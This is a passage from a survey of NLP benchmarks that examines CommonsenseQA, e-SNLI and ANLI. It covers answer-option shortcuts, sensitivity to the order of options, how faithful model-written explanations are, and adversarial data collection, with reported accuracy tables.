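Some evidence from CommonsenseQA supports the same conclusion. *Towards Automated Error Analysis* (2022) describes a search for rules that predict when RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, will be wrong. Some of the rules identified questions only by topic, such as American states. Gaps in knowledge would produce that pattern, whereas a general weakness in inference should affect all topics.

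Talmor and colleagues estimated that BERT-large would reach about 75% with 100,000 training examples, roughly ten times as many as the training set contains. *Shortcutted Commonsense* (Branco, Branco and colleagues, 2021) reported 73.8% on the development set for RoBERTa-large, using only the existing training questions. RoBERTa's better pretraining therefore raised the score about as much as ten times more questions were expected to. This makes sense if a model gets most of the knowledge it needs from general text.

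This doesn't mean that the models only associate words. Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks*, used two different measures and found that BERT drew on relevant commonsense knowledge when it answered CommonsenseQA questions. But most questions need only a short inference. The solver recalls a few facts about each option and checks them against the conditions in the question, so CommonsenseQA mainly tests whether a model has those facts.

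Two sets of explanations written by people make these steps explicit. For CoS-E, crowd workers explained the answers to CommonsenseQA questions. ECQA, from 2021, also explains why each wrong option is wrong, which suits a dataset whose difficulty comes from its distractors. Models can also use generated text of this kind as extra input. *Commonsense Evidence Generation and Injection in Reading Comprehension* (2020) reports 79.1% on the development set for a RoBERTa model given automatically generated background statements.

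### Answering without the question

Some multiple-choice tests have options that give the answer away. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) describes a simple check for this, in which a model sees the options without the question. If the options don't give the answer away, the model should be about as accurate as if it always chose the most common answer position.

CommonsenseQA passes this check. When Branco and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on the options alone, it scored 21.8% on the development set, and another model scored 18.4%. On PIQA, a test of physical common sense with two options per question, RoBERTa-large scored 73.5% without the question and 79.5% with it.

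The construction of CommonsenseQA helps explain the difference. Waterfall, bridge and valley appear together in three questions, and each is the correct answer to one of them, so the words alone can't show which is correct in a given question. A model that had learned to recognize the two added distractors could rule them out, but it would still have to guess among the three targets, which limits its accuracy to about 33% when all three questions in a group are included.

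Much stronger models don't do better. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) showed GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet only the answer options for up to 1,000 questions from each of twelve benchmarks and took a majority vote. The vote was right on 14% of the CommonsenseQA validation questions, compared with 84% on HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the likely continuation of a scene, and 88% on PIQA. With five options, three models guessing at random would produce a correct majority on 10% of questions if they guessed independently and on 20% if they always agreed, so the 14% gives no sign that the models found a shortcut in the options.

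A model can also succeed legitimately without seeing the question, by inferring it from the answer options. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) found that GPT-5 correctly answered 55.7% of the questions in ARC, a school science test, from the options alone. The written reasoning of several models showed that they often tried to infer the missing question. When they chose the right option after trying this, they had usually inferred the question correctly. *BenchMarker* therefore counts a shortcut only if the models find the answer without inferring the question, which happened on 4% of the CommonsenseQA items.

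As with the older word problems, a model that can answer without the question doesn't necessarily ignore the question when it is there. Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, tested this with 820 questions from six datasets, including CommonsenseQA. They paired questions that had the same two options but different correct answers, as the river questions do. A model that looked only at the options could do no better than chance. Twelve models ranked in nearly the same order as on the original questions, so the top models did not rank highly because of the options alone.

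Branco and colleagues found that CommonsenseQA also held up better than the other three tests they used when an automatic search replaced words with near-synonyms to make a model fail. RoBERTa-large still lost 20 points on CommonsenseQA, from 73.8% to about 54%, but it lost 49 on PIQA. After training on CommonsenseQA, the model scored 68.7% on PIQA without any PIQA training, so some of what it had learned was useful on another test.

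### The order of the options

The order of the options can also change a model's answer. In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) gave GPT-4 a CommonsenseQA question that it correctly answered with "hen house". When they reordered three of the options, it chose "outside bedroom window".

They then looked for the best and the worst order for each question, using their knowledge of the right answer.

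| CommonsenseQA accuracy, 2023 | Original order | Worst orders | Best orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 84.3% | 71.7% | 94.6% |
| InstructGPT | 72.3% | 48.3% | 91.4% |

An ordinary test would not produce such extreme scores, because nobody arranges the options against the model. But the gap shows that, for GPT-4, the order of the options decided whether the answer was right on about 23% of the questions.

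Pezeshkpour and Hruschka think this happens when a model is unsure between two or three options and then favors certain positions. When they asked GPT-4 to rank the options, the right answer was among its first two 95.1% of the time. When they removed the other three options, its accuracy barely changed, at 84.2%. GPT-4 could already rule out most of the distractors but had trouble choosing between the last two. Some of the questions may also be flawed. One asks what most items in retail stores are even when they are on sale, and offers both "overpriced" and "expensive", a choice on which people could reasonably disagree.

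*A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) reports that one open model's CommonsenseQA score ranged from 77.6% to 82.6% depending on the separator character in the prompt.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

Because the official test answers are private, researchers usually report accuracy on the development (or validation) set. Balepur and colleagues did so in *BenchMarker*, where ten models from 2024 and 2025 averaged about 78%. Two small Gemini models probably lowered that average, since they scored 53% and 56% across all of the paper's twelve benchmarks.

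The table shows scores from October 2026. The *General Decision Models* (2026) scores cover 200 questions. *Byte Language Models* (2026) compares models that read text as word pieces with models that read it byte by byte. Both papers presumably used development questions too.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-piece model | 200 million | 53.2% | *Byte Language Models* |
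| Byte model | 200 million | 52.5% | *Byte Language Models* |
| Word-piece model | 3 billion | 64.6% | *Byte Language Models* |
| Byte model | 3 billion | 69.1% | *Byte Language Models* |
| Intern-Decision-0.8B | 0.8 billion | 54.5% | *General Decision Models* |
| kev-0.8b | 0.8 billion | 56.5% | *General Decision Models* |
| SII-Decision-4B | 4 billion | 82.5% | *General Decision Models* |
| kev-4b | 4 billion | 83.5% | *General Decision Models* |
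| kev-9b | 9 billion | 80.5% | *General Decision Models* |
| kev-27b | 27 billion | 88.5% | *General Decision Models* |
| SII-Decision-27B | 27 billion | 91.0% | *General Decision Models* |

Models with less than a billion parameters still score about the same as BERT-large did in 2018, while those with 4 billion come close to GPT-4's 2023 score. Size can't be the main reason for the apparently large jump between 3 and 4 billion, because the models in *Byte Language Models* are base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, and the scoring also differs. As *What Survives a Loop?* (2026) explains, a tester can rank the options by the probability a language model assigns them, or train an extra component to score each pair of question and option. *Byte Language Models* ranks options by probability, adding up the log probabilities of all the pieces of each option. Each extra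 piece lowers the sum, which puts longer options at a disadvantage, and 44% of CommonsenseQA answers have more than one word.

With 200 questions, the standard error is about two percentage points for scores near 90% and almost three for scores near 80%. Chance may therefore explain why the 9-billion-parameter model scored lower than the 4-billion one, and why the best model scored higher than the 88.9% that people scored. CommonsenseQA can still distinguish a 0.8-billion-parameter model from a 4-billion one, but it is no longer much use for ranking the strongest models.

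A higher score may not mean better common sense in other settings either. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on eight tasks that require unstated everyday knowledge and on four benchmarks similar to CommonsenseQA, but not CommonsenseQA itself. After they controlled for model size and general ability, the benchmark scores consistently helped predict performance on only a few of the eight tasks, most clearly one about characters' false beliefs and one about whether physical events are plausible. The scores were of little use in predicting how well a model would recognize sarcasm.

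## e-SNLI: inference labels with written explanations

A model that sees only the hypothesis picks the right label for about two thirds of the pairs in SNLI, the dataset that e-SNLI extends. By contrast, a model that sees only the answer options in CommonsenseQA does no better than guessing. Crowd workers wrote both datasets, but SNLI's workers wrote a different kind of sentence.

### Why the hypotheses give away their labels

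SNLI's premises come almost entirely from Flickr30k, a collection of about 160,000 literal captions for some 30,000 photos. Bowman and colleagues had workers write one hypothesis per label for each caption, so the labels are balanced and a model gains nothing by favoring one. But the workers knew the label before they wrote each hypothesis, and it influenced their choice of words.

A worker can quickly write a caption that must be true by replacing specific words with general ones, such as "dogs" with "animals" or "in a field" with "outdoors". For a caption that might be true, the worker can add something the original leaves open, such as that two people are friends. For one that must be false, the worker need only give the people something else to do, such as sleeping. Camburu and colleagues mention "animal" and "outdoors" as typical of entailment, "friends" and "old" of neutral hypotheses,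 and "nobody" and "sleeping" of contradictions. The instructions may have contributed to these patterns, since their example of a true caption was "There are animals outdoors."

In one SNLI pair, the premise is that a man inspects the uniform of a figure in some East Asian country, and the hypothesis is that the man is sleeping. All five workers who judged the pair called it a contradiction, so the label is sound. A person needs the premise to reach that label, but a model that has learned to associate "sleeping" with contradiction can reach it from the hypothesis alone. Checking whether labels are correct can't reveal this shortcut.

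### How workers wrote the explanations

Camburu and colleagues expected that a model relying on shortcuts would have more difficulty producing explanations than labels. They showed 6,325 workers pairs of premises and hypotheses with the correct labels, and asked why each label was right. In one pair, the premise describes a man leaning over a pickup truck, and the hypothesis is that he is touching a truck. The explanation is that leaning over the truck implies touching it. Each training pair has one explanation, and each validation and test pair has three.

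The workers first highlighted the words they considered essential, under rules that depended on the label:

- *Entailment:* at least one word in the premise
- *Contradiction:* at least one word in each text
- *Neutral:* words in the hypothesis only

Workers then wrote an explanation that used at least half of the highlighted words, spelled the same way, along with other words to connect them. The web page rejected explanations that were shorter than three words or copied the premise or hypothesis. Each explanation also had to be understandable on its own, so "Anyone can knit, not just women" was better than "It cannot be inferred they are women".

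Some workers still submitted empty formulas, such as "Just because [entire premise] doesn't mean [entire hypothesis]". Camburu and colleagues listed these templates and searched the dataset for close matches. They found matches in 11% of the explanations and had these rewritten.

In the final count, based on 1,000 random examples, 9.62% of the explanations were wrong. The error rate was 19.55% for entailment, 9.38% for contradiction and 7.26% for neutral pairs. Entailment has a stricter standard because the explanation must justify every part of the hypothesis that is not in the premise, while one good reason is enough for the other two labels. Workers often gave only one reason for entailment pairs as well. In many of these pairs, the hypothesis also nearly repeats part of the premise, which leaves little to explain. If the labels were balanced, the three rates would average about 12% rather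 than 9.62%, so either the sample contained unusually few entailment pairs or one of the figures is wrong.

### Right labels with wrong explanations

To find out whether shortcuts also produce explanations, Camburu and colleagues trained one network to write an explanation from the hypothesis alone and another to predict the label from it. On the first 100 test pairs, the second network got 66 labels right, but the first wrote only 6.83 correct explanations. (The fraction comes from partial credit for incomplete explanations.)

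The comparison is somewhat unfair, because random guessing would get about 33 labels right and practically no explanations. A comparison with a network that could also read the premise is more informative. That network, which chose a label and then explained it, got 80 of the same 100 labels right, and 34.68% of its explanations for those 80, or about 28, were correct. Adding the premise thus raised the number of correct labels by about a fifth and the number of correct explanations fourfold.

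The label-first network shared one representation of the two texts between a label classifier and an explanation writer. Its training minimized a weighted sum of two errors,

L = αL_label + (1 − α)L_explanation,

with α set to 0.6. Camburu and colleagues also built explanation-first models, in which one network writes an explanation and a second network predicts the label from the explanation alone. In one version, the writer had an attention mechanism, which lets a network concentrate on different words of the input as it writes.

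| 2018 model | Label accuracy | Correct explanations | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.01% | – | – |
| Label first | 83.96% | 34.68% | 22.40 |
| Explanation first | 81.59% | 49.8% | 24.14 |
| Explanation first, with attention | 81.71% | 64.27% | 27.58 |

The model with the best explanations was more than two points less accurate on labels than the model with the worst. Writing the explanation first may not fully account for the better explanations, because Camburu and colleagues tuned the label-first model for label accuracy and the other two for explanation quality, and adding attention alone raised the explanation score by about 14 points. They graded only 100 pairs, so each score has a standard error of around five points, but the gap between 34.68% and 64.27% is too large to be noise.

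The two measures differed even more on MultiNLI, an NLI dataset that covers many kinds of written and spoken English. The label-first model, trained only on e-SNLI, averaged 57.16% on the labels, well above chance. Of its explanations for correctly labelled pairs, 1.92% were correct, a figure consistent with one in 52. Most of the rest were nonsense or off topic. A model of the same design without explanation training scored 57.00% on the labels, so learning to explain barely affected label accuracy on unfamiliar text. *NILE* (2020) reports more correct explanations than the attention model produced, on both SNLI and a sample of 100 MultiNLI pairs.

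Papers that report "e-SNLI accuracy" usually mean only the share of SNLI labels that a model got right. For example, *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) reports 85.5% for Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters. The model also wrote explanations, but their quality has no effect on this figure. The e-SNLI scores that Hsieh and colleagues reported for small models are label accuracies too. Such scores measure performance on SNLI, so a model can raise them with any shortcut that works on SNLI.

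### Why automatic scores mislead

Grading explanations by hand is slow, but BLEU is an unreliable automatic substitute. This measure from machine translation counts the word sequences that two texts share. Camburu and colleagues compared the third worker-written explanation of each test pair with the other two and got a BLEU score of 22.51. The label-first model scored 22.40, although about two thirds of its graded explanations were wrong. The attention model scored 27.58, higher than the workers' own explanations.

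Word overlap is a poor measure of an explanation's quality, partly because a pair can have several good explanations with few words in common. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, reject BLEU for this reason and add that it correlates poorly with human judgments. A single word can also make an explanation wrong. One model generated the explanation that three firemen "putting out of a subway station" were not necessarily fighting a fire. The firemen were coming out of the station, and the explanation received no credit because of the wrong verb, though that error would hardly affect the overlap.

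Another approach is to test whether a model can predict the label from the explanation alone. Camburu and colleagues trained a network to do this with the human explanations, and it was right 96.83% of the time. With a stronger model, T5-base (220 million parameters), Wiegreffe and colleagues reached 97.67%, and adding the premise and hypothesis raised this by only about one point. On CommonsenseQA, the model chose the right option only 68.63% of the time when given the explanation and the options but not the question.

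The main reason is probably the wording. The workers knew the label, had to write self-contained explanations, and tended to use a different sentence pattern for each label. Neutral explanations often have the form "Just because X doesn't mean Y", entailment explanations "X implies Y", and contradiction explanations "One cannot X and Y simultaneously". The template filter removed only explanations that filled these patterns with whole premises and hypotheses. In principle, an explanation doesn't have to reveal its label. For example, "A woman is a person" explains why "A woman is in the park" entails "A person is in the park" and contradicts "There is no person in the park".

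An explanation-first model can therefore get the right label from a meaningless explanation. In one test pair, a doctor and her assistant are looking through medical manuals, and the hypothesis is that a man is eating a sandwich. The attention model wrote that a person cannot be looking at "a medical and a book at the same time". The second network, which saw only that explanation, correctly answered "contradiction", presumably because of the form of the sentence.

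Wiegreffe and colleagues also measured how adding an explanation affects the label accuracy of a model that can see the premise and hypothesis. Human explanations raised accuracy by 7.77 points, while those that T5 wrote along with its own predictions lowered it by 0.86. Human explanations are probably more accurate, but the people who wrote them were also shown the correct label, so the gain may come largely from explanations revealing that label.

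### Plausible and faithful explanations

Under these grades, an explanation is correct if it gives a good reason for the label. It is faithful only if it reflects what determined the model's answer. Suppose a model labels the pair about the sleeping man a contradiction only because of the word "sleeping", then explains that nobody can sleep while inspecting a uniform. That explanation is correct but unfaithful. If the model instead wrote that pairs containing "sleeping" are usually contradictions, the explanation would be faithful, but a grader would mark it wrong.

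People wrote the e-SNLI explanations to justify the correct labels, not to describe how a model chose its answer. Comparing a model's explanations with them can therefore show only whether the model's explanations are plausible. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020), a thesis that includes the e-SNLI experiments, leaves open how to verify that a generated explanation is faithful to how the model chose its answer.

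Explanation-first models solve part of the problem, because their label depends on the explanation by design. But the network that writes the explanation may be using a shortcut. Wiegreffe and colleagues point out that it has to implicitly predict a label before it can generate an explanation for it.

### Contradictory explanations and shared causes

Researchers have since used e-SNLI for several tests of faithfulness. The simplest is to look for explanations that contradict each other. In *Make Up Your Mind!* (Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues, 2019), the explanation-first attention model labelled a pair about a snowboarder an entailment, with the explanation "Snowboarding is done outside." When the hypothesis was slightly different, it predicted a contradiction, with the explanation "Snowboarding is not done outside."

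The search for such cases had four steps:

1. Take an explanation that the model has given for a pair.
2. Turn it into an opposing statement by removing "not" or by switching to the sentence pattern of another label.
3. Use a second network, trained to work backwards from a premise and an explanation, to write a hypothesis that might lead the model to make this statement.
4. Give the premise and the new hypothesis to the model, and check whether its explanation matches one of the opposing statements exactly.

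The search started from SNLI's test pairs and found 540 distinct contradictions. In a sample of 100, 82 of the new hypotheses were realistic, so the researchers estimated about 443 genuine cases, or 4.5% of the test set. The method probably missed many others, because it detected only contradictions that matched the wording of the statement it searched for.

Two contradictory explanations can both be faithful. If the model treated snowboarding as an outdoor activity in one case but not in the other, each explanation accurately reports its reasoning, and the fault is in the reasoning itself.

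Wiegreffe and colleagues tested another requirement of faithfulness, that the label and the explanation depend on the same things. They fine-tuned T5-base to produce both together. In one test, they added noise to the model and checked whether labels and explanations were similarly robust to it. In the other, they used gradients, which measure how strongly each input word affects an output, to check whether the same words influenced both. The model did well on both tests, which is encouraging but doesn't establish faithfulness, since a label and a misleading explanation can depend on the same words.

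### Adding a word to change the answer

A more direct test is to make the model change its answer and see whether its explanation mentions the cause. In *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* (2023), Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues inserted words into e-SNLI pairs until a T5-base model changed its prediction. One hypothesis described a musician in a black suit as "a tall person in a suit", and the model answered "neutral". When they inserted "blue" before "suit", the model answered "contradiction", which is reasonable, but its explanation, "A man is not a tall person", left out the word that had changed the answer.

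They trained four versions of the model, which differed in whether the explanation depended on the predicted label and in whether one network or two produced the label and explanation. For 31% to 37% of the test pairs, they found at least one insertion that changed the predicted label without appearing in the explanation. They tried many insertions on each pair and needed only one to succeed, so these figures don't measure how often explanations are unfaithful in ordinary use. No version was consistently more faithful than the others.

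Atanasova and colleagues also tested whether an explanation is enough to justify the model's answer. In one example, the model labelled a pair neutral and gave the explanation "Just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." They turned the two halves of this explanation into a new premise and hypothesis, and the model answered "entailment". They could build such pairs for only 39% to 45% of the test items, and the answer changed for about a fifth of these.

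Siegel and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that a model could pass the insertion test by repeating its whole input as the explanation, because it would then never leave out an important word. A useful explanation has to mention important words more often than unimportant ones, so the researchers measured the correlation between how much an inserted word changed the model's predictions and whether the explanation mentioned it. A correlation of 0 means that the mentions don't indicate which words mattered.

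The size of the change is the total variation distance,

TVD = ½ Σ |P(x) − Q(x)|,

where P and Q are the probabilities of each label before and after the insertion. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, give an example from Qwen2.5-72B. The premise describes an older man sweeping the ground while someone enters a building, and the hypothesis is that he is outdoors. When they changed "building" to "greyish building", the probability of entailment rose from 0.2% to 93.8% and that of neutral fell from 99.8% to 6.1%, a distance of about 0.94. The model explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors and said nothing about "greyish". That is a sensible explanation, but the man had been sweeping the ground before the change too.

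### Faithfulness and model size

In the 2024 experiments, when Llama 2 gave the label first, the correlation on e-SNLI was 0.245 with 7 billion parameters, 0.227 with 13 billion and 0.411 with 70 billion. When it gave the explanation first, the correlations were lower (0.141, 0.189 and 0.304), and label accuracy fell by 10 to 12 points. Explaining first therefore did not make the models more faithful, although it had produced the best explanations in 2018.

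The 2025 experiments covered 75 models from 13 families, with open models ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Siegel and colleagues asked the instruction-tuned models for explanations of different lengths, because a longer explanation is more likely to mention an inserted word whether or not it affected the answer. They then measured how well a mention predicted that the word had changed the answer. On average across e-SNLI and two commonsense datasets, larger models within each family gave more faithful explanations, and faithfulness rose with accuracy.

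In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had each model say whether one text entails another, then edit the text as little as possible so that its own answer would change. The model then judged the edited text. The table shows how often the answer changed on e-SNLI with the basic prompt, and what share of the edits fell on words that people had highlighted as evidence.

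| Model | Answer changed | Edits on highlighted words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.4% | 24.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.7% | 34.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.8% | 41.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 87.2% | 48.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 52.8% | 32.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.4% | 42.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 84.4% | 46.6% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94.7% | 46.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 93.7% | 49.3% |

Some of the lower figures mean less than they seem to. A model that answered yes to a share p of texts regardless of content would give two different answers 2p(1 − p) of the time, which is at most 50%. The two smallest Qwen models barely exceed 50%, and the two smallest Llama models are far below it, so the Llama models mostly repeated their first answer whatever they had changed in the text.

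The test also measures editing skill as well as self-knowledge, because a model may know which words mattered and still write a poor edit. The model's first answer doesn't have to be right. In the example that illustrates the prompt, the model accepts that "An animal is running outside" entails that a dog is chasing a ball across a grassy field, when the entailment runs the other way.

Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models also choose evidence more like people do. For Qwen on e-SNLI, however, that improvement stopped at 7 billion parameters, while larger models kept getting better at changing their own answers. Prompting could also make edits look more human without making them more faithful. When Llama-3.1-8B first had to list the words behind its answer, the share of its edits on highlighted words rose from 41.7% to 52.7%, but its answer changed no more often than before.

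Other tests give less support for a steady effect of model size. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures whether a model's explanations help other models predict its behavior. The explanations helped for every model in the main comparison, but the benefit was no longer consistently linked to size once models passed a modest level of ability. The paper also cites earlier studies that found mixed or negative effects of size.

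When larger models score higher, they may still not be better at reporting how they reached an answer. On e-SNLI, the reason a person would give is often also the best way to find the label. A model that is usually right and has learned to write plausible explanations can therefore appear faithful just because the plausible reason and the best method coincide. Siegel and colleagues suggest testing this with tasks that have several plausible ways to reach the answer. A change to the input that affected only some of these methods would show whether the model had named the one it used.

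## ANLI: inference problems written to fool a model

SNLI's task did not discourage workers from using words that gave away the label. Nie and colleagues discouraged this in ANLI by having writers work against a trained NLI model and paying them a bonus for each hypothesis that the model got wrong, provided that other people confirmed the label. Nearly all ANLI contexts also have more than 20 words, compared with 14% of SNLI's premises.

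### One round of collection

Nie and colleagues collected the data in three rounds, each with a stronger adversary model than the last. A round worked like this:

1. The writer receives a context and a target label, such as contradiction.
2. The writer composes a hypothesis that fits the target label but that the adversary model might get wrong.
3. The model labels the pair, and the writer sees the probability it gives to each label.
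4. If the model chose the target label, the writer tries again with the same context and label, up to 5 times in round 1 and 10 times in later rounds. If the model chose another label, the writer explains why it probably went wrong.
5. Two other people judge each pair that fooled the model. If both agree with the writer, the pair counts as a verified error. If only one does, a third person breaks the tie. When two of these verifiers agree on a different label, they overrule the writer, and when nobody agrees, the researchers discard the pair.
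6. The researchers split the pairs into training, development and test sets, then train a new model on the enlarged training data for the next round.

The model disagreed with the writer on 18.5% of all hypotheses, but in step 5 the verifiers confirmed only about half of these as model errors (9.5% of all hypotheses). A writer trying to beat a good model can easily write a hypothesis that doesn't fit the target label.

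The development and test sets contain only verified model errors. The training set also contains pairs that the model got right and pairs on which the verifiers overruled the writer. Nobody checked the labels of the pairs that the model got right, and the error rates imply that these make up roughly 85% or more of the training set. A model fine-tuned on ANLI is therefore trained mostly on items that an earlier model got right, but tested only on items that an earlier model got wrong.

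In one example from round 2, the context, taken from Wikipedia, defines a melee weapon as any weapon used in direct hand-to-hand combat, in contrast to ranged weapons, which act at a distance. The target label was contradiction, and the writer wrote the hypothesis "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat." The adversary model answered "entailment". The writer explained that melee weapons are good for hand-to-hand combat "but NOT ranged". One of the first two verifiers chose contradiction and the other neutral. The third chose contradiction, so the item went into the development set with the writer's label.

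The hypothesis takes nearly all its words from the context, and half of it is true, which may be why the model accepted it. The neutral vote is also understandable, because the definition gives what melee weapons are used for but doesn't strictly exclude other uses.

### The three rounds

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary model | BERT-large | Several RoBERTa models | Several RoBERTa models |
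| Its training data | SNLI and MultiNLI | The same, plus FEVER and round 1 | The same, plus round 2 |
| Source of contexts | Wikipedia | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, news, fiction, court and debate transcripts, how-to guides, an older NLI dataset |
| Number of contexts | 2,080 | 2,694 | 6,002 |
| Training items | 16,946 | 45,460 | 100,459 |
| Development and test items | 1,000 each | 1,000 each | 1,200 each |
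| Attempts, mean (median) | 3.4 (2) | 6.4 (4) | 6.4 (4) |
| Verified errors as a share of hypotheses | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |

Nie and colleagues used a version of the fact-checking dataset FEVER that pairs claims with evidence. In rounds 2 and 3, they trained several RoBERTa models that differed only in their random starting points and picked one at random for each turn. This kept writers from exploiting the quirks of a single model.

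Writers had to work harder as the models improved. The average time per verified error rose from 199 seconds in round 1 to 355 in round 2. In round 3, on Wikipedia contexts alone, the share of verified errors fell again, to 6.9%, and the average number of attempts rose to 7.4. Round 3 looks slightly easier than round 2 in the table only because it introduced new kinds of text.

### Results in 2019

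The table shows accuracy on the test sets. "All data" means SNLI, MultiNLI, FEVER and all three rounds of ANLI. XLNet was another leading language model at the time.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, adversary in round 1 | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa, adversary in round 2 | 68.7% | 19.3% | 22.0% |
| RoBERTa, adversary in round 3 | 71.2% | 44.3% | 20.4% |
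| BERT-large, all data | 57.4% | 48.3% | 43.5% |
| XLNet, all data | 67.6% | 50.7% | 48.3% |
| RoBERTa, all data | 73.8% | 48.9% | 44.4% |
| RoBERTa, all data, hypothesis only | 49.7% | 46.3% | 42.8% |

BERT-large scored zero on round 1 because the test set contains only items it got wrong. The RoBERTa adversaries did slightly better on their own rounds because each item had to fool only one of several models. They still scored well below the chance level of 33%, so the writers had mostly found weaknesses that the models shared.

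Training on a round's data raised RoBERTa's score on that round's test, from 19.3% to 44.3% on round 2 and from 20.4% to 44.4% on round 3. But the RoBERTa model trained on all the data, which scored 92.6% on SNLI, was still wrong on more than half of the items in rounds 2 and 3. XLNet outscored it on those rounds, although RoBERTa did better on SNLI and MultiNLI. The writers had been trying to fool RoBERTa.

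### Why RoBERTa did little better without the context

On round 1, the full RoBERTa model beat the hypothesis-only version by 24 points. On rounds 2 and 3, reading the context gave RoBERTa almost no advantage. The gaps were 2.6 and 1.6 points, which is within sampling noise for test sets of 1,000 and 1,200 items.

This could mean either that the test items were too hard for RoBERTa or that the training data were too poor to teach it inference. To find out which, Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa on ANLI alone and tested it on MultiNLI. It scored about 86%, the same as a BERT model trained on nearly six times as many examples, drawn from SNLI and MultiNLI itself. They concluded that the training data were good and the test items were very hard.

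Other results support the first half of that conclusion. For example, adding ANLI to the training data raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 62.1% to 80.6% on a separate test of numerical reasoning.

But useful training data can still contain shortcuts. The hypothesis-only scores on ANLI are 9 to 16 points above chance. When Nie and colleagues trained a hypothesis-only model on SNLI and MultiNLI, it scored 71.8% on SNLI but only 29% to 33% on the three rounds of ANLI. A hypothesis-only model trained on ANLI alone scored 51.0%, 42.6% and 41.5% on those rounds. The writers had evidently avoided the patterns in SNLI and MultiNLI but introduced some new ones. Nie and colleagues suggest that contradictions may contain more negation.

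The selection of items probably also contributed to the small gap. Rounds 2 and 3 contain only items that a RoBERTa model got wrong after reading the context, so another RoBERTa model that reads the context is likely to make the same mistakes.

### Writers the model had never seen

Nie and colleagues also tested models on items by writers whose work is not in the training data, so that the models could not benefit from learning writers' habits, as they can on CommonsenseQA.

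| Trained on | Model | Whole ANLI test set | Unseen writers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI and MultiNLI | BERT-large | 19.8% | 19.9% |
| SNLI and MultiNLI | RoBERTa | 31.1% | 31.4% |
| All data | BERT-large | 49.3% | 44.2% |
| All data | XLNet | 55.1% | 52.0% |
| All data | RoBERTa | 53.7% | 49.7% |

The figures suggest that writers' styles had a modest effect, although Nie and colleagues call the differences negligible and conclude that the models don't rely too much on style. Models trained on all three rounds scored three to five points lower on the unseen writers' items than on the whole test set. Models not trained on ANLI did equally well on both, so the unseen writers' items were apparently no harder in themselves. The whole test set includes those items, so the gap between familiar and unfamiliar writers must be larger than the table shows. Still, most of the gain from training on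 ANLI carried over to the new writers.

### What kinds of inference the items need

To see what fooled the models, Nie and colleagues had an expert label the kinds of inference needed for 500 development items from each round. An item can need several kinds, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Kind of inference | Example (context → hypothesis) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
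| Reasoning and outside facts | A biker hit a lamppost → the lamppost was stationary (entailment) | 53% | 59% | 63% |
| Numbers | A 2004 film is a remake of a 1978 film of the same name → the film is both 41 and 15 years old (entailment) | 38% | 32% | 10% |
| Tricky: wordplay, word order, implied meaning | Greg gave all the information he felt comfortable sharing → he gave some of it (contradiction) | 22% | 20% | 27% |
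| Standard: negation, "and", comparison, cause | A politician's brother was a novelist → the brother was a novelist and a politician (neutral) | 18% | 21% | 27% |
| Word meaning | A journalist died by assassination → somebody "laid waste" to him (entailment) | 13% | 21% | 27% |
| References and names | A crowd chanted a goose's name → the crowd believed they knew its name (entailment) | 13% | 20% | 18% |

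Some of these labels depend on more than the text. The film item's writer explained that the year was 2019, and a model answering in 2026 would have good reason to reject the hypothesis. In the item about Greg, "all" logically implies "some", so the model's answer of entailment was defensible. The label is contradiction because people who say "some" usually mean "not all".

*ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) extended this analysis to all 3,200 development items, with 40 finer categories. A linguist spent several hundred hours on the work and marked an item as needing a kind of inference only if a person would need it to reach the label. The broad categories are similar to those in the table, except that a "basic" category combines word meaning and standard inferences.

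Judging by the full count, numerical items probably became less common in round 3, but the drop was less sharp than in the sample of 500. They made up 40.8% of round 1, 38.5% of round 2 and 20.3% of round 3. The adversaries may have learned from the earlier rounds to handle numbers, which would have led writers to try something else, but the new sources probably mattered more. Wikipedia articles tend to open with dates, and about 40% of the Wikipedia items involved numerical inference, compared with 3.5% of the fiction items. The share fell only slightly between rounds 1 and 2, which used different adversaries but the same source.

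Williams and colleagues measured difficulty by the average probability a model assigned to the correct label. In the 2020 version of the paper, which covered mostly smaller models, they found references the hardest category. In the published 2022 version, they tested five stronger models, all fine-tuned on ANLI and other NLI data, and found tricky inferences the hardest for all five, followed by reasoning and references.

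Numerical items were the easiest on average, but the other categories were so close together that the averages barely support a ranking. Across the five models, the mean probability of the correct label was 0.61 for numerical items, 0.58 for basic items, 0.57 for reasoning items, and 0.56 for both tricky and reference items. Tricky items had the lowest mean probability for only one model, ALBERT-XXLarge, which was the best overall.

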